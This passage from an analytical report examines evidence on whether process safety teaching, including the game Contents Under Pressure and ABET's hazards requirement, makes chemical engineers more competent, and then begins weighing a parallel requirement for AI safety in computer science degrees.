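Choices use up working time and can change three scores, for safety, productivity and the player's reputation. The player sees each score as a smiling or frowning face, while the number stays hidden. According to *Exploring Engineering Students' Decision Making Priorities in a Digital Plant Environment* (Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues, 2022), a player whose score falls to −100 fails on that measure and loses points from the final score, and the game resets the measure to −50.

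In one dilemma, an employee finds a minor leak. The player can ignore it, which helps productivity, or write extensive reports, which helps safety. Suppose productivity is at −90 and the reports would lower it by 15 points (these numbers are invented, but the rule is the game's own). A player who writes the reports fails on productivity, loses points and starts again at −50. A player who ignores the leak avoids the failure for now but reduces safety.

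In this example, the cautious player ends up with a productivity score 40 points higher than before the leak. A real manager who missed production targets that badly might lose the job, so safety is probably easier to choose in the game than at work. It is also easier to notice. When the player points at a card, the icons of the measures it would affect flash. They don't show whether the score will rise or fall, but a flashing hard hat shows that the choice affects safety, a cue nobody at T2 had when the company raised its batch size by a third.

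Stransky and colleagues analyzed how 82 seniors in four ABET-accredited programs played the game. No student's safety score fell below −20, and every student reached the maximum of 100 at some point. Seventy-seven percent kept a positive reputation score throughout. Students did worst on productivity, where every student had a negative score at some point and 65 of the 82 failed at least once.

The researchers collected records from 185 students but kept only these 82. They excluded students who had replayed parts of the game, since these players knew what was coming, and students whose records they couldn't pair with other data. Some of the replayers may have been the students who cared most about their overall score, and so about productivity.

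These results don't prove that students put safety first, because the safety score may be generous. In a 2019 pilot, some students kept it high without consistently choosing the safest option. The developers revised the game afterwards, but Anastasio and colleagues still planned to adjust how it awards points. Stransky and colleagues drew a different lesson from the results, that teachers should explain how to balance safety against production and other demands. Every player was a senior in a design or process safety course, so the results also can't show how much of their caution came from being taught about safety.

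### What the written instrument scores

The same group wrote a questionnaire, the Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument (EPSRI), which presents five dilemmas and takes about 45 minutes. *Authentic process safety decisions in an engineering ethics context* (Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the second dilemma, which inspired the game. In it, the student is an engineer at a chemical plant in the suburbs of a major city. A severe hurricane is coming, and a flood could cause an explosion. The student can ask for volunteers to help the plant through the storm, rely on the plant's construction, or answer "can't decide."

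The student then rates, from 1 to 5, how much each of a dozen considerations affected the decision. They belong to three levels in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development:

- **Pre-conventional reasons** concern the student's own interests, for example the personal sacrifice that keeping a unit running can require.
- **Conventional reasons** concern people close by, such as employees who might be hurt operating unfamiliar equipment.
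- **Post-conventional reasons** concern the wider public, such as the communities that an unattended plant might harm.

Two students who both rate these three examples 3, 4 and 5 get the same moral reasoning scores on these items, even if one asks for volunteers and the other sends everybody home, because the instrument scores their reasons rather than their choice. This is deliberate, and it is sensible for this dilemma, because staying endangers the workers and leaving may endanger the town. But a high score doesn't mean that a student would make the safer decision, let alone notice a hazard nobody had pointed out.

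Butler could not fully validate the instrument in *The creation, validation, and implementation of the Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument* (2018). She dropped one dilemma and six considerations and marked another 22 considerations for revision. When students talked through the dilemmas aloud, they mainly used post-conventional reasoning, although the instrument didn't put all of them in that category. Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues later published a validation study, *Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument* (2023), which used factor analysis to check whether answers meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. Burkey Lab's web page for the game *Contents Under Pressure* describes the instrument as sensitive enough to measure the effects of ethics teaching. That would make it useful for comparing courses, but it wouldn't show that the scores predict what engineers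 do.

### The same students on paper and in the game

In the fall of 2019, 148 seniors at three universities filled in the instrument at the start of term and later played the game, which asks similar questions about the reasons for a decision. In a 2020 paper, Stransky and colleagues compared the average ratings, as well as one pair of nearly identical questions at each level.

| Kind of reason | All questions: instrument | All questions: game | Matched question: instrument | Matched question: game |
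|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 3.66 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Conventional | 3.91 | 4.13 | 4.74 | 4.29 |
| Post-conventional | 4.64 | 4.28 | 4.78 | 4.08 |

On the questionnaire, students rated the public interest far above everything else. In the game, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 0.98 points to 0.40. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire had prompted students to give the answer they thought was right, and that the game, with its deadlines and demanding colleagues, had produced more realistic answers.

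This is plausible, and it is a problem for any course that judges its success by what students write about case studies. But the study's design leaves other explanations open. Every student took the questionnaire before the game, so some of the change may have come from the course in between or from growing tired of the questions. Students rated the impact of each consideration in the questionnaire but its relevance in the game. Only 37 students answered the matched post-conventional question in both. The conventional ratings rose when averaged across all the questions but fell on the matched question, so the choice of questions affects the result.

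The description "more realistic" also needs a standard of comparison. Based on Kohlberg's theory, the researchers expected people of college age to reason conventionally, but the students still gave post-conventional reasons the highest average in the game. A stronger test would compare the game's results with the students' later decisions at work. The researchers disclose that they, their universities and Filament Games jointly own the game and may profit from it.

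The sources disagree more deeply about what students need to learn. Stransky and colleagues cite T2 among accidents that resulted from poor ethical decisions, whereas the CSB blamed ignorance of the hazard. If the CSB is right, an engineer who cared a great deal about the safety of people in Jacksonville could still have gone on running the batches. Their other example, a 2013 explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Louisiana, better supports Stransky and colleagues' view. By their account, staff there changed the process without the usual review because the paperwork would have taken time and money. Teaching judgment might prevent an accident like that, but students would still need to be taught chemistry.

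### Comparison groups

Measuring what a course or game adds requires a comparison with similar students who went without it. Anastasio and colleagues planned to compare two classes of seniors at their universities. The 2018 seniors took the instrument before and after ordinary teaching, and the 2019 seniors took it before and after a course that included the game. The team had not finished the analysis when it described the plan.

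Even a finished comparison would measure the game's effect with the questionnaire, whose answers the same group considers unrealistic. The 148 seniors also started the term with an average of 4.64 out of 5 for post-conventional reasons, so the game could have raised that average by at most 0.36.

Louisiana State University (LSU) compared students' technical work almost by accident. In spring 2017 it added process safety to its third-year plant design course, devoting 13 of the 38 lectures to the subject. The juniors studied reactive hazards, HAZOP and ways of judging whether a plant's safeguards are sufficient. That year's seniors had missed the new material. Volunteers from industry and the faculty rated both classes' design projects on a five-point scale.

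One of the seventeen questions was about process safety. On it, 80 percent of the 334 evaluations of junior projects gave a 4 or 5, compared with 76 percent of the 354 evaluations of senior projects. Junior projects got the top mark in 49 percent of evaluations and senior projects in 41 percent. The four-point difference in marks of 4 or 5 could easily be due to chance, while the eight-point difference in top marks probably isn't if the evaluations are independent. But several people presumably rated each project, which makes the numbers less reliable than they look.

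The comparison was also unfair to the seniors. The juniors' assignment required a HAZOP and a risk analysis, while the seniors' required less detail, so part of the juniors' advantage may just reflect the difference in assignments. And LSU asked the volunteers only whether a project recognized the considerations in OSHA's process safety standard, which few of them had experience in judging. In 2018 LSU replaced this question with more specific ones, such as whether students had made a table of chemical reactivity and used HAZOP to find a worst-case scenario. These should measure technical skill much better, but by then the seniors had taken the new course, so LSU no longer had an untaught group for comparison.

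The reports from Northeastern and Minnesota Duluth on their redesigned curricula did not include a comparison group of untaught students, so they can't show how much more students learned because of the changes.

### Before and after a course

Before-and-after studies are easier to run because they need only one class. In *Impact of Immersive Training on Senior Chemical Engineering Students' Prioritization of Process* (2021), Stransky, Hill and colleagues had 187 seniors at three universities rank five priorities in a chemical plant. The students then had 30 days to play *Contents Under Pressure* before ranking the priorities again.

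Before the game, students gave safety an average rank of 1.11, where 1 is the most important, so at least 89 percent of them must have put it first. Productivity came next at 2.70, followed by budget at 3.05, time at 3.90 and personal relationships at 4.23. After the game, personal relationships had risen considerably, budget had fallen, and safety had slipped slightly.

The researchers wanted students to see how complicated real decisions are. They weren't trying to move safety up the students' list of priorities, where it had almost no room to rise. The rise of personal relationships on that list is consistent with their aim, since the game penalizes players who neglect family and colleagues. But the same students were taking a design or process safety course, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the course's influence from the game's. It's also debatable whether this change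 makes someone a better engineer. A person who values colleagues more might protect them from a hazard, or might hesitate to report a friend's mistake.

The rankings also don't match the later records of play well. Students ranked productivity second and personal relationships last, but students playing the game let productivity collapse and looked after their reputations. Reputation and relationships differ, and the two papers cover different samples, but the mismatch is another reason to doubt what students say about their priorities.

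The other before-and-after study was done at LSU. *Development of a Learning Module to Teach Chemical Engineering Students About Moral Reasoning* (Melvin and Ardoline, 2024) describes two class sessions that an engineer and two philosophers developed for seniors. The students discussed Kohlberg's levels, several ethical theories and why a decent person might make a dangerous decision at work. They answered the EPSRI at the start of the first session, when 34 were present, and at the end of the second, when 38 were present.

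Students' choices barely changed in three of the five dilemmas, which were about choosing a safer material, reporting a suspected fault and refusing to tamper with equipment. In the hurricane dilemma, the share who would leave the plant empty rose from 12 percent (four students) to 24 percent (nine students). In a dilemma about replacing a harmful chemical at some risk to production, the share willing to explore alternatives rose from 79 to 92 percent. Students also gave less weight to production and company resources.

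Melvin and Ardoline ran no statistical test because they had taught the module only once. If the two sets of answers came from separate groups, chance would produce shifts this large about one time in five for the hurricane and one in eight for the chemical. A test that compared each student's answers before and after the module might give stronger evidence of a change, but four students in the second survey hadn't taken the first.

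Teaching to the test is a bigger problem. Between the two surveys, the class discussed two of the EPSRI's dilemmas, and the teachers showed how the follow-up questions matched Kohlberg's levels, so the students had learned something about how the questionnaire works before they took it again. At the usual pace, answering the EPSRI twice would take about 90 of the two sessions' 130 minutes, so either the teaching was very short or the students rushed their answers.

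The students' answers to the hurricane dilemma may not have improved. Melvin and Ardoline treat the shift toward leaving the plant empty as moral progress because it keeps colleagues out of danger. This protects personal safety but may weaken process safety, because with nobody there to respond to a failure, the plant could explode and injure its neighbors.

### What students think of the teaching

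Teachers can use opinion surveys to judge whether students will put any effort into a course. In the 2019 pilot of *Contents Under Pressure*, students rated the game on five aspects of motivation, using a scale where 4 means "somewhat agree" and 5 means "agree." Interest scored highest at 4.90 and usefulness lowest at 4.41. Many said the game reflected what might happen at work, although some disliked the economic damage caused by putting safety first.

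That frustration might be the game's most useful result, because engineers will face the same conflict in their jobs. But students who hadn't yet worked in a plant couldn't easily judge whether the game was accurate, and enjoying a lesson is weak evidence of learning from it.

Courses may also matter less than teachers hope. Stransky, Butler and colleagues (2023) asked students why they believed they would handle safety decisions in a particular way. The students overwhelmingly cited experience from internships, volunteering and even shop jobs. People don't always know where their beliefs come from, so courses may have influenced them too. But researchers who ignore internships could easily attribute to a course something students learned in an internship.

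### Which outcomes improved

Recall has probably improved the most, since many students who pass a SAChE test can't have known all of the material beforehand. AIChE could cheaply measure how much they learn by also giving the final test at the start of a course and sending students a few of the questions again a year later.

The best available figure for technical skill is LSU's four-point difference in good ratings, or eight points for the top mark, but both come from an unfair comparison. None of the studies reviewed here shows that students became better at finding hazards in an unfamiliar design. Testing this is feasible, since Stransky and colleagues (2021) mention a program in which students carried out HAZOPs on university campus facilities.

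The evidence on judgment is the least conclusive. Students' answers changed with the setting, and their priorities shifted after the game, but no study showed that they made safer decisions. According to the 2021 paper, an earlier study of the game found a change in moral reasoning whose extent was "limited to the duration of the immersion." This could mean that the change ended with the game or that the game was too short to produce a larger one, and neither reading suggests a lasting gain.

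*Using Immersive Virtual Experiment to Develop Safety Mindset and Process Operation Skills* (Wong, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual experiment at Singapore Polytechnic that aims to teach both skill and judgment. Testing the two together would be closer to an engineer's work than testing either one alone.

### The study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would pair departments with similar students, teachers and access to internships. One department in each pair would introduce a required process safety course, and the other would continue as before for a few years. AIChE could offer money and teaching help to departments in random order, so that the most enthusiastic ones don't all end up in the same group.

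Every student would take the same test before the course and again at graduation. One part would cover facts, and SAChE's 2010 recommendations, which Harding and colleagues list, would be a reasonable guide to its content. The recommendations also call for proficiency in at least one method of identifying hazards, so in the technical part students would carry out a HAZOP on a design they had never seen. Examiners who didn't know each student's department would mark it.

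A test of judgment would need to hide that it is about safety. Students could get an ordinary assignment to raise a reactor's output by a third on a tight deadline. The examiners would record who asked whether the cooling could handle the extra heat, and who still insisted on an answer after an actor playing the manager told them to hurry.

The study would have to be large, because students in the same department resemble each other. The number needed in each group is approximately:

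students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² × [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here *d* is the smallest improvement worth detecting, measured in standard deviations, *m* is the number of students tested per department and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between departments. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. An improvement of *d* = 0.3 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Detecting it with *m* = 40 and *r* = 0.1 would take about 850 students, or 22 departments, in each group. The whole study would involve roughly a fifth of the chemical engineering students who graduate in the United States each year.

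The researchers would repeat the test about five years later, when many of the graduates would be making decisions about real plants. Losing half of them by then would make the study only slightly less sensitive. With 20 people left per department, it could still detect an improvement of about 0.32 standard deviations. The greater risk is that mostly engineers who still care about safety would reply, so the researchers would need to compare the test scores at graduation of those who replied and those who didn't.

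## Working engineers and accident records: the evidence on competence

Nobody has followed students from a process safety course into their jobs, so most of the evidence on working engineers comes from questionnaires in which engineers report what they learned at university and employers rate their recruits. Accident records are more objective, but many things besides education affect them.

### What engineers remember being taught

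AIChE's magazine *Chemical Engineering Progress* asked its readers how much process safety education they had received as undergraduates. In January 2022, AIChE reported that 40 percent had received none and 37 percent had received less than one semester.

AIChE also reported that 77 percent of readers felt their process safety education had been inadequate. This figure comes from a separate question about readers' opinions, and it equals the sum of the 40 and 37 percent groups only by coincidence. Readers may have been satisfied with two good lectures or wanted more after a whole course.

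The published answers aren't broken down by year of graduation, so they can't show whether the ABET requirement made a difference. If careers last 40 years and every graduating class is equally common among the readers, the nine classes from 2013 to 2021, which graduated after the first reviews under the new rule began, would make up about 23 percent of the readership. The survey would have produced the same result if all of them had taken a full semester of process safety and nobody older had, or if the rule had changed nothing and 23 percent of students in every decade had taken a course.

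The survey probably also undercounts safety teaching within other courses, because an engineer who graduated in 1990 could easily have forgotten a lecture on relief valves in a course on fluid flow. It still suggests that most of these readers learned process safety mainly after university, if they learned it at all. Some of them now supervise the graduates whose training the requirement was meant to improve.

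### How the profession rates its graduates

A comparison of American engineers who graduated before and after 2012 would be much more useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Most of the available studies of graduates' competence come from other countries.

For *Graduates' Competency in Essential Process Safety Topics Required in the Downstream Industry*, Sofri, Reddy Prasad and Bin Azri (2023), who work in Brunei, surveyed students, recent graduates and employees. About half of the respondents had studied in Brunei, and the others had attended universities in countries such as Australia, India and the United Kingdom. Of the 84 people who answered, 59 had a relevant background.

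The employees were most dissatisfied with graduates' knowledge of six topics: asset integrity (keeping aging equipment sound), economics, process control, software, toxicology and risk management. Hazard management, which they considered one of the most important topics, was not among the six. This is mildly encouraging, but only about 26 employees took part, including a professor and an investment analyst.

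Employees and recent graduates put chemistry among the five most important process safety topics, while undergraduates chose toxicology. If this difference is real, students may underestimate chemistry, the subject that matters most for reactive hazards. But only four recent graduates took part, and one called himself knowledgeable about process safety. Sofri and colleagues suggest that graduates become less sure of their knowledge once they see how large the subject is in industry. Four people are too few to establish that, but it is a plausible reason to distrust engineers' self-ratings.

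IChemE, the British-based institution, carried out a larger study, *Assuring competence in process safety for chemical engineers* (Conlin and Nicholls, 2024). It defines competence as the ability to use skills and knowledge to do a job effectively and efficiently, to an established standard. Of the 492 members who answered its survey, 94 percent accepted this definition, but 55 percent disagreed that the process safety standard for their own career stage was clearly defined.

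Respondents also ranked 18 process safety competencies by importance. Hazard identification came first, and understanding chemical reaction hazards came thirteenth. That low rank gives some support to AIChE's decision to write a broad clause on hazards instead of the narrow one the CSB had requested, because many chemical engineers probably never run a dangerous reaction. But the ranking closely matched what the members had done in the previous six months, and Conlin and Nicholls suspect that recent experience influenced it. Engineers who judge importance by recent experience will underrate hazards that rarely cause trouble.

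Conlin and Nicholls describe a session at an IChemE safety conference where students and recent graduates seemed to feel they had developed little process safety competence at university and most of it on placements or in jobs. IChemE's accreditation requirements already cover process safety, so requiring the subject evidently doesn't guarantee that graduates feel competent. Some members who answered the survey also worried that competence was deteriorating. They gave no measurements, and 83 percent of respondents were mid-career or later, when people often think newcomers know less than newcomers used to.

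IChemE has one check on what engineers do at work. Applicants for chartered status, its main professional qualification, must show that they have identified and dealt with process safety issues in their jobs. They typically apply five to eight years after graduating. IChemE could compare how graduates of different departments do on this part of the application, although this would leave out those who never apply. The application guidance for Fellow, a higher grade, mentions safety only once.

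### ABET's earlier reform

Accreditors rarely find out what effect their rules have on graduates. Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues were surprised by how little systematic research existed on this, given how central accreditation is to higher education. ABET is a partial exception, because it commissioned a large study of an earlier reform.

In 1996 ABET's board approved Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), which shifted attention from the courses a program offered to what its students learned. Programs had to assess their students on eleven outcomes, including teamwork, ethics and the ability to apply mathematics. ABET began using the criteria in 1998 and made them mandatory in 2001, according to Peterson's *A longitudial study of the ABET outcomes based accreditation model* (2024).

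*The Changing Face of Engineering Education* (Lattuca, Terenzini and colleagues, 2006) describes the design of the *Engineering Change* study, which compared 1994 and 2004 graduates. The researchers surveyed graduates of more than 200 programs at 40 institutions, in seven disciplines that included chemical engineering. Answers came from 5,494 of the 1994 graduates and 4,330 of the 2004 graduates, or 42 and 34 percent of those contacted. Graduates rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, their own ability at the time they graduated. The researchers adjusted the averages for differences in students' backgrounds and universities.

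They also asked 1,622 employers how recent graduates had changed over the previous seven to ten years. The employers rated broader areas than the graduates did, so the rows below match only approximately.

| Ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Change seen by employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | None |
| Design and problem-solving | 3.67 | 3.89 | Modest decline in problem-solving |
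| Communication | 3.74 | 3.97 | Modest improvement |
| Group skills | 3.83 | 4.22 | Modest improvement |
| Lifelong learning | 3.40 | 3.49 | Modest improvement |
| Societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | Some decline in understanding the context of their work |

The 2004 graduates rated themselves higher than the 1994 graduates did on all nine of the study's measures, including three not shown here. The average gap was 0.36 standard deviations, which would put a typical 2004 graduate at about the 64th percentile of the 1994 group. But the graduates reported their largest gain in societal and global issues, roughly the same area in which employers thought they had become worse. Employers at large companies that recruit nationally were more positive, and the researchers suggest that those companies may have noticed the improvement first.

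The timing of the survey is a more serious weakness. The researchers collected all their data in the 2003–04 academic year, so the 1994 graduates were rating the abilities they had ten years earlier. Engineers with ten years of experience know how much they still had to learn when they graduated, so they may rate their younger selves more harshly than new graduates rate themselves. This alone could produce higher ratings in 2004, even if teaching had not improved.

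Lattuca and colleagues defend self-ratings as an adequate substitute for objective measures when comparing groups. In the executive summary of their study, they cite correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between the two. Averaging removes random errors, since some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, but not an error that everybody in one group shares, such as one caused by ten years of hindsight. The researchers had planned to use scores from the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, an early step toward an engineering license, but they couldn't get permission.

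It's also unclear how much of the change was due to ABET. Seventy percent of program chairs credited it with a moderate or strong influence on the curriculum, but only 28 percent of professors did. Eighty-two percent of the professors credited themselves with the changes in their own courses. The researchers used statistical models to connect changes in programs with students' experiences, and those experiences with ability. Graduates who remembered clear teaching and helpful feedback rated their abilities more highly. But the same people supplied both answers, and those with fond memories of university might have overrated both the teaching and their own abilities.

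The researchers could have tested ABET's influence more directly by checking whether programs with early EC2000 reviews improved first. They knew each program's review schedule, but in the analyses they describe, they only adjusted for it.

Some readers still took the study as proof. Indiana University Indianapolis' *Program Review and Assessment Committee* (2006) records a member's view that the study "shows clearly the benefits of effective assessment." The minutes include employers' view that the 2004 graduates were better prepared on several indicators but omit the two declines, which appear in the attached executive summary.

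EC2000 was a much larger change than the hazards requirement, which obliges programs only to cover a topic. It produced a moderate gain on a measure that probably overstates its effect, so the hazards requirement might be expected to achieve less. However, the 2004 graduates rated themselves barely higher than the 1994 graduates in mathematics, which engineering degrees had always taught thoroughly, and much higher in societal issues, where the 1994 graduates had rated themselves lowest. Process safety also started from a low level in many departments, so a small amount of teaching might make a noticeable difference.

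The study also offers some reassurance to professors who fear that new material will crowd out existing material. Although programs put more emphasis on professional skills, neither the graduates nor their employers reported a decline in mathematics and science.

### Reactive accidents before the requirement

The most detailed count of the accidents that the CSB hoped to prevent ends in June 2001. For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), CSB investigators searched more than 40 data sources and found 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions in the United States since January 1980. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people, about five a year.

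The count shows what engineers would need to know to prevent such accidents. Runaway reactions accounted for 35 percent of them, and contact between incompatible chemicals caused 36 percent. Reaction vessels made up only a quarter of the equipment involved, and storage tanks and other process equipment more than 65 percent.

This limits what departments can achieve by adding reactive hazards to the reactor design course, the change that looked most promising in the surveys of teaching. A student who has mastered a reactor's heat balance may still not think about which chemicals must be kept apart. SAChE's reactivity course addresses this problem with a compatibility matrix.

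More than 90 percent of the accidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. Education could help prevent such accidents by teaching engineers to realize when they should look for this information. The companies that the CSB surveyed generally didn't use the available computer tools and reference works.

The investigators found reports of causes and lessons for only 20 percent of the accidents, or about 33. Among the accidents with some information about causes, more than 60 percent involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards, and nearly half involved poor procedures for handling chemicals. An accident could fall into both groups. These findings fit the CSB's later argument about T2, but they don't show whether the engineers lacked knowledge or had it and skipped the analysis.

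The CSB concluded that the data were not good enough to establish the number, severity or causes of reactive accidents, or to analyze trends in their frequency. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* on one of its recommendations to OSHA repeats this conclusion. The 167 accidents are therefore those that investigators could find, and they make a poor baseline for judging a rule approved ten years later.

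The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also collects accident reports from companies, and its reporting requirements predate the hazards requirement. But when the CSB examined the EPA's rules in 2002, the rules covered chemicals because they were toxic or flammable, not because they were reactive, and companies didn't have to classify an accident as reactive. The number of accidents reported to the EPA could therefore fall even if there were no fall in reactive accidents, the kind that prompted the change to the curriculum.

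### The CSB's new study

The CSB is updating its 2002 work. The Federal Research Division of the Library of Congress is conducting the new study on its behalf, according to a federal notice (CSB, 2023). Only two of the 24 recommendations from 2002 were still open when the notice was published. The researchers plan to examine trends in recent reactive accidents and how companies manage the hazards, but the results don't appear to have been published.

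The CSB's survey may reveal little about education. In its draft questionnaire, the CSB says it will survey 24 randomly selected companies. With a sample that small, a finding that half of companies test their chemicals would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The questionnaire also asks why each company started its program for managing reactive hazards. The seven possible reasons it offers include accidents, regulation and requests from customers, but not hiring engineers who had learned about reactive hazards at university.

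The accident data might be more useful if the researchers classify causes as the CSB did in 2002. If they found another 33 accidents with known causes, the number involving poor identification or evaluation of hazards would have to fall from about 20 to 12 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Such a large drop would be surprising, and better company procedures could still have caused it.

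Individual CSB investigations since 2012 have a similar limitation. A finding that an engineer didn't recognize a hazard counts against the requirement only if the engineer studied under it, and someone running a plant in 2015 had probably graduated too early to have done so. Investigators could help by recording when the people who made the important decisions graduated and what they had studied. They would also need the same information from similar plants that had no accident, for the reason that made T2 inconclusive.

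The CSB investigates too few accidents for this to produce an answer quickly. It has typically sent investigators to four to six major accidents a year, but to only one in fiscal 2022 and none in fiscal 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rise in Chemical Accidents Should Augment Safety Board Response*. Staff shortages and board vacancies had left it with a backlog.

### Accident reports since 2020

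Since March 2020, companies have had eight hours to report to the CSB any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. These reports provide the best current federal count of serious chemical accidents, although they aren't limited to reactive ones. Inspectioneering's *CSB releases chemical incident data from reporting rule* (2022) gives an early total, the CSB gives one for April 2025, and Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* gives the latest.

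| Date of count | Total reports | Deaths | New reports per month since the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 162 | 25 fatalities | 6 |
| April 2025 | 495 | Fatalities at 76 facilities | 10 |
| Late 2025 | 586 | 90 reports involving deaths | 12 |

The monthly figures are calculated from the totals, and the period for the first row begins when the rule took effect. Reports have become more frequent. In the three months ending in November 2025, the CSB received 46 reports, or about 15 a month. The increase was especially steep in fiscal 2023, when reportable accidents rose by 51 percent and fatal ones by 78 percent, according to Bloomberg Law.

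Companies may simply have become better at reporting. The rule was new in 2020, and some plants may not have known about it. But if companies had mainly begun to report less serious accidents, the share involving deaths should have fallen. That share was about 15 percent at all three dates, if each of the 25 fatalities in the first row is counted as a separate accident. This weakly suggests that serious accidents really increased, or that companies at first left out fatal accidents as often as other accidents.

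Neither explanation shows much about chemical engineering degrees. The series starts eight years after ABET began applying the hazards requirement, so it can't be used to compare accidents before and after. Even if accidents really have become more common, the increase might have been larger without the requirement.

### How large an effect could accident records show?

Even perfect records might not reveal a requirement that worked. The expected effect is roughly:

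fall in accidents = share of engineers taught under the rule × reduction in their decisive errors × share of accidents that depend on such errors

By the end of 2025, thirteen classes had graduated since the first reviews under the new rule began. If careers last 40 years and the classes are of equal size, these graduates make up 13/40 of chemical engineers, or about a third. A decisive error is one without which the accident would not have happened. If such errors matter in a quarter of accidents, and the teaching leads these graduates to make 20 percent fewer of them, accidents would fall by 0.325 × 0.20 × 0.25, or about 1.6 percent.

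The CSB has received about 100 reports a year under its rule, so the requirement would prevent one or two of them annually. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 100 up or down by about 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of *f* at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, researchers would need approximately this many accidents in each of two periods, one before the change and one after:

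accidents per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − *f*) ÷ *f*²

The table applies this formula to the example and to three more favorable cases. The 60 percent comes from the CSB's 2002 finding on poor hazard identification and evaluation, and is a high estimate for all chemical accidents.

| Case | Engineers taught under the rule | Fewer decisive errors | Accidents that depend on them | Fall in accidents | Years of data needed in each period |
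|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 32.5% | 20% | 25% | 1.6% | 590 |
| Much stronger effects | 32.5% | 50% | 60% | 9.8% | 16 |
| The example, once all engineers have studied under the rule | 100% | 20% | 25% | 5% | 61 |
| Much stronger effects, once all engineers have studied under it | 100% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 1.5 |

These inputs are assumptions, and some of them probably exaggerate the effect. The calculation treats every recent graduate as newly taught and every older engineer as untaught, although many departments taught process safety before 2012 and others still teach very little. Recent graduates also seldom make the final decisions about a plant's design. The calculation may also understate the effect, because many people leave engineering partway through their careers, which makes recent classes a larger share of those who remain.

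The calculation also assumes that nothing else affects accidents. In the two cases where every engineer has studied under the rule, researchers would have to wait until about 2052 and compare accidents with those of several decades earlier. By then, changes in the chemical industry would almost certainly have overwhelmed the effect of a university course.

The requirement could be worthwhile even if its effect is too small to detect. If it prevents 1.6 accidents a year and 15 percent of them would have been fatal, it prevents a fatal accident about every four years, which might easily justify a few hours of teaching. But this argument relies on the assumed 20 percent, which accident records can't confirm.

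### Company training and other causes

If accidents did fall noticeably, companies could reasonably claim much of the credit. *Addressing Educational Gaps for Process Safety in Both Academia and Industry*, a 2013 conference abstract, reports that members of AIChE's safety division had worked with CCPS for decades on continuing education for practicing engineers. In IChemE's survey, members put their employers' training and coaching among their most important sources of process safety knowledge. Engineers who graduated in 1995 and those who graduated in 2015 have probably had some of both kinds of training.

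OSHA issued its process safety standard in 1992 and the EPA issued similar rules in 1996, so many of today's engineers have spent their whole careers in plants that must follow them. The number of accidents also depends on how much the industry produces.

Company training could also hide a real effect of the requirement. If a large company gives every recruit a month of process safety training, a graduate who learned nothing about the subject at university might catch up with one who took a required course. The requirement would then save the company some training time but prevent no accidents there. Its effect on accidents should be larger at small companies that offer no such training. Counting accidents by company size would therefore be a better test than using a national total, although each group would contain even fewer accidents.

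## Computer science degrees and the case for requiring AI safety

ABET's hazards requirement made a safety subject compulsory in nearly all American chemical engineering degrees, which gives advocates of requiring AI safety a precedent. Nobody has shown, however, that the requirement made chemical engineers more competent. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Computer science is the obvious degree in which to teach it, and ABET accredits that degree too. But the precedent is limited, mainly because many computer science departments don't seek accreditation.

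### How computing degrees are steered

ABET reviews computing degrees through a separate commission, whose lead society, CSAB, began as an independent accreditor. According to its *About Us* page, CSAB was incorporated in 1984 and accredited its first programs in 1986. The number of accredited computer science programs grew from 124 in 1990 to 359 in 2023, according to *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science* (Schilling, 2025).

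Accredited computing programs, like engineering programs, must meet general criteria as well as those for their own discipline. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to the 2026–27 reviews, require all computing degrees to cover "principles and practices of security and privacy in computing". Students must also study the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society, and graduates must be able to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles. The additional criteria for computer science cover subjects such as algorithms, programming languages and operating systems. They don't mention AI, so a department can keep its accreditation without teaching the subject.

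Some related degrees have stricter rules that don't apply to computer science. Cybersecurity students must apply the concepts of risk, "adversarial thinking" and "systems thinking", which would be useful to anyone testing an AI system. Data science students must study algorithmic fairness.

Program criteria for computing degrees, unlike those for engineering, can add a student outcome, and departments must then regularly assess how well students attain it. CSAB could therefore propose an AI safety outcome, for example that graduates be able to identify foreseeable ways an AI system might cause harm and test for them. An evaluator could then ask for evidence from students' work instead of a line in a syllabus.

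Universities also get curriculum guidelines from three professional societies: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), known as CS2023, divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas, including artificial intelligence, security, and "Society, Ethics, and the Profession."

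ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI wanted every graduate to know certain core topics, but their *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that they kept this core to a minimum and let departments choose which areas to emphasize. Kumar and Raj justify this flexibility in *Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)* on the grounds that one size does not fit all. Kumar, who co-chaired the work, still wanted to make ethics "unavoidable," according to Hurley's *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics ‘unavoidable’ in computer science* (2024). Guidelines alone can't make ethics unavoidable, because universities are free to ignore them.

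ABET requires only some of what the societies recommend. Oudshoorn, Raj and colleagues explain in *The Value of ABET Accreditation to Computing Programs* that the committee responsible for the computer science criteria kept them short so that departments could specialize and experiment.

### The departments that go without

In 2018, Oudshoorn and colleagues checked 21 leading American computer science departments and found that 12 had no ABET accreditation for their computer science degree:

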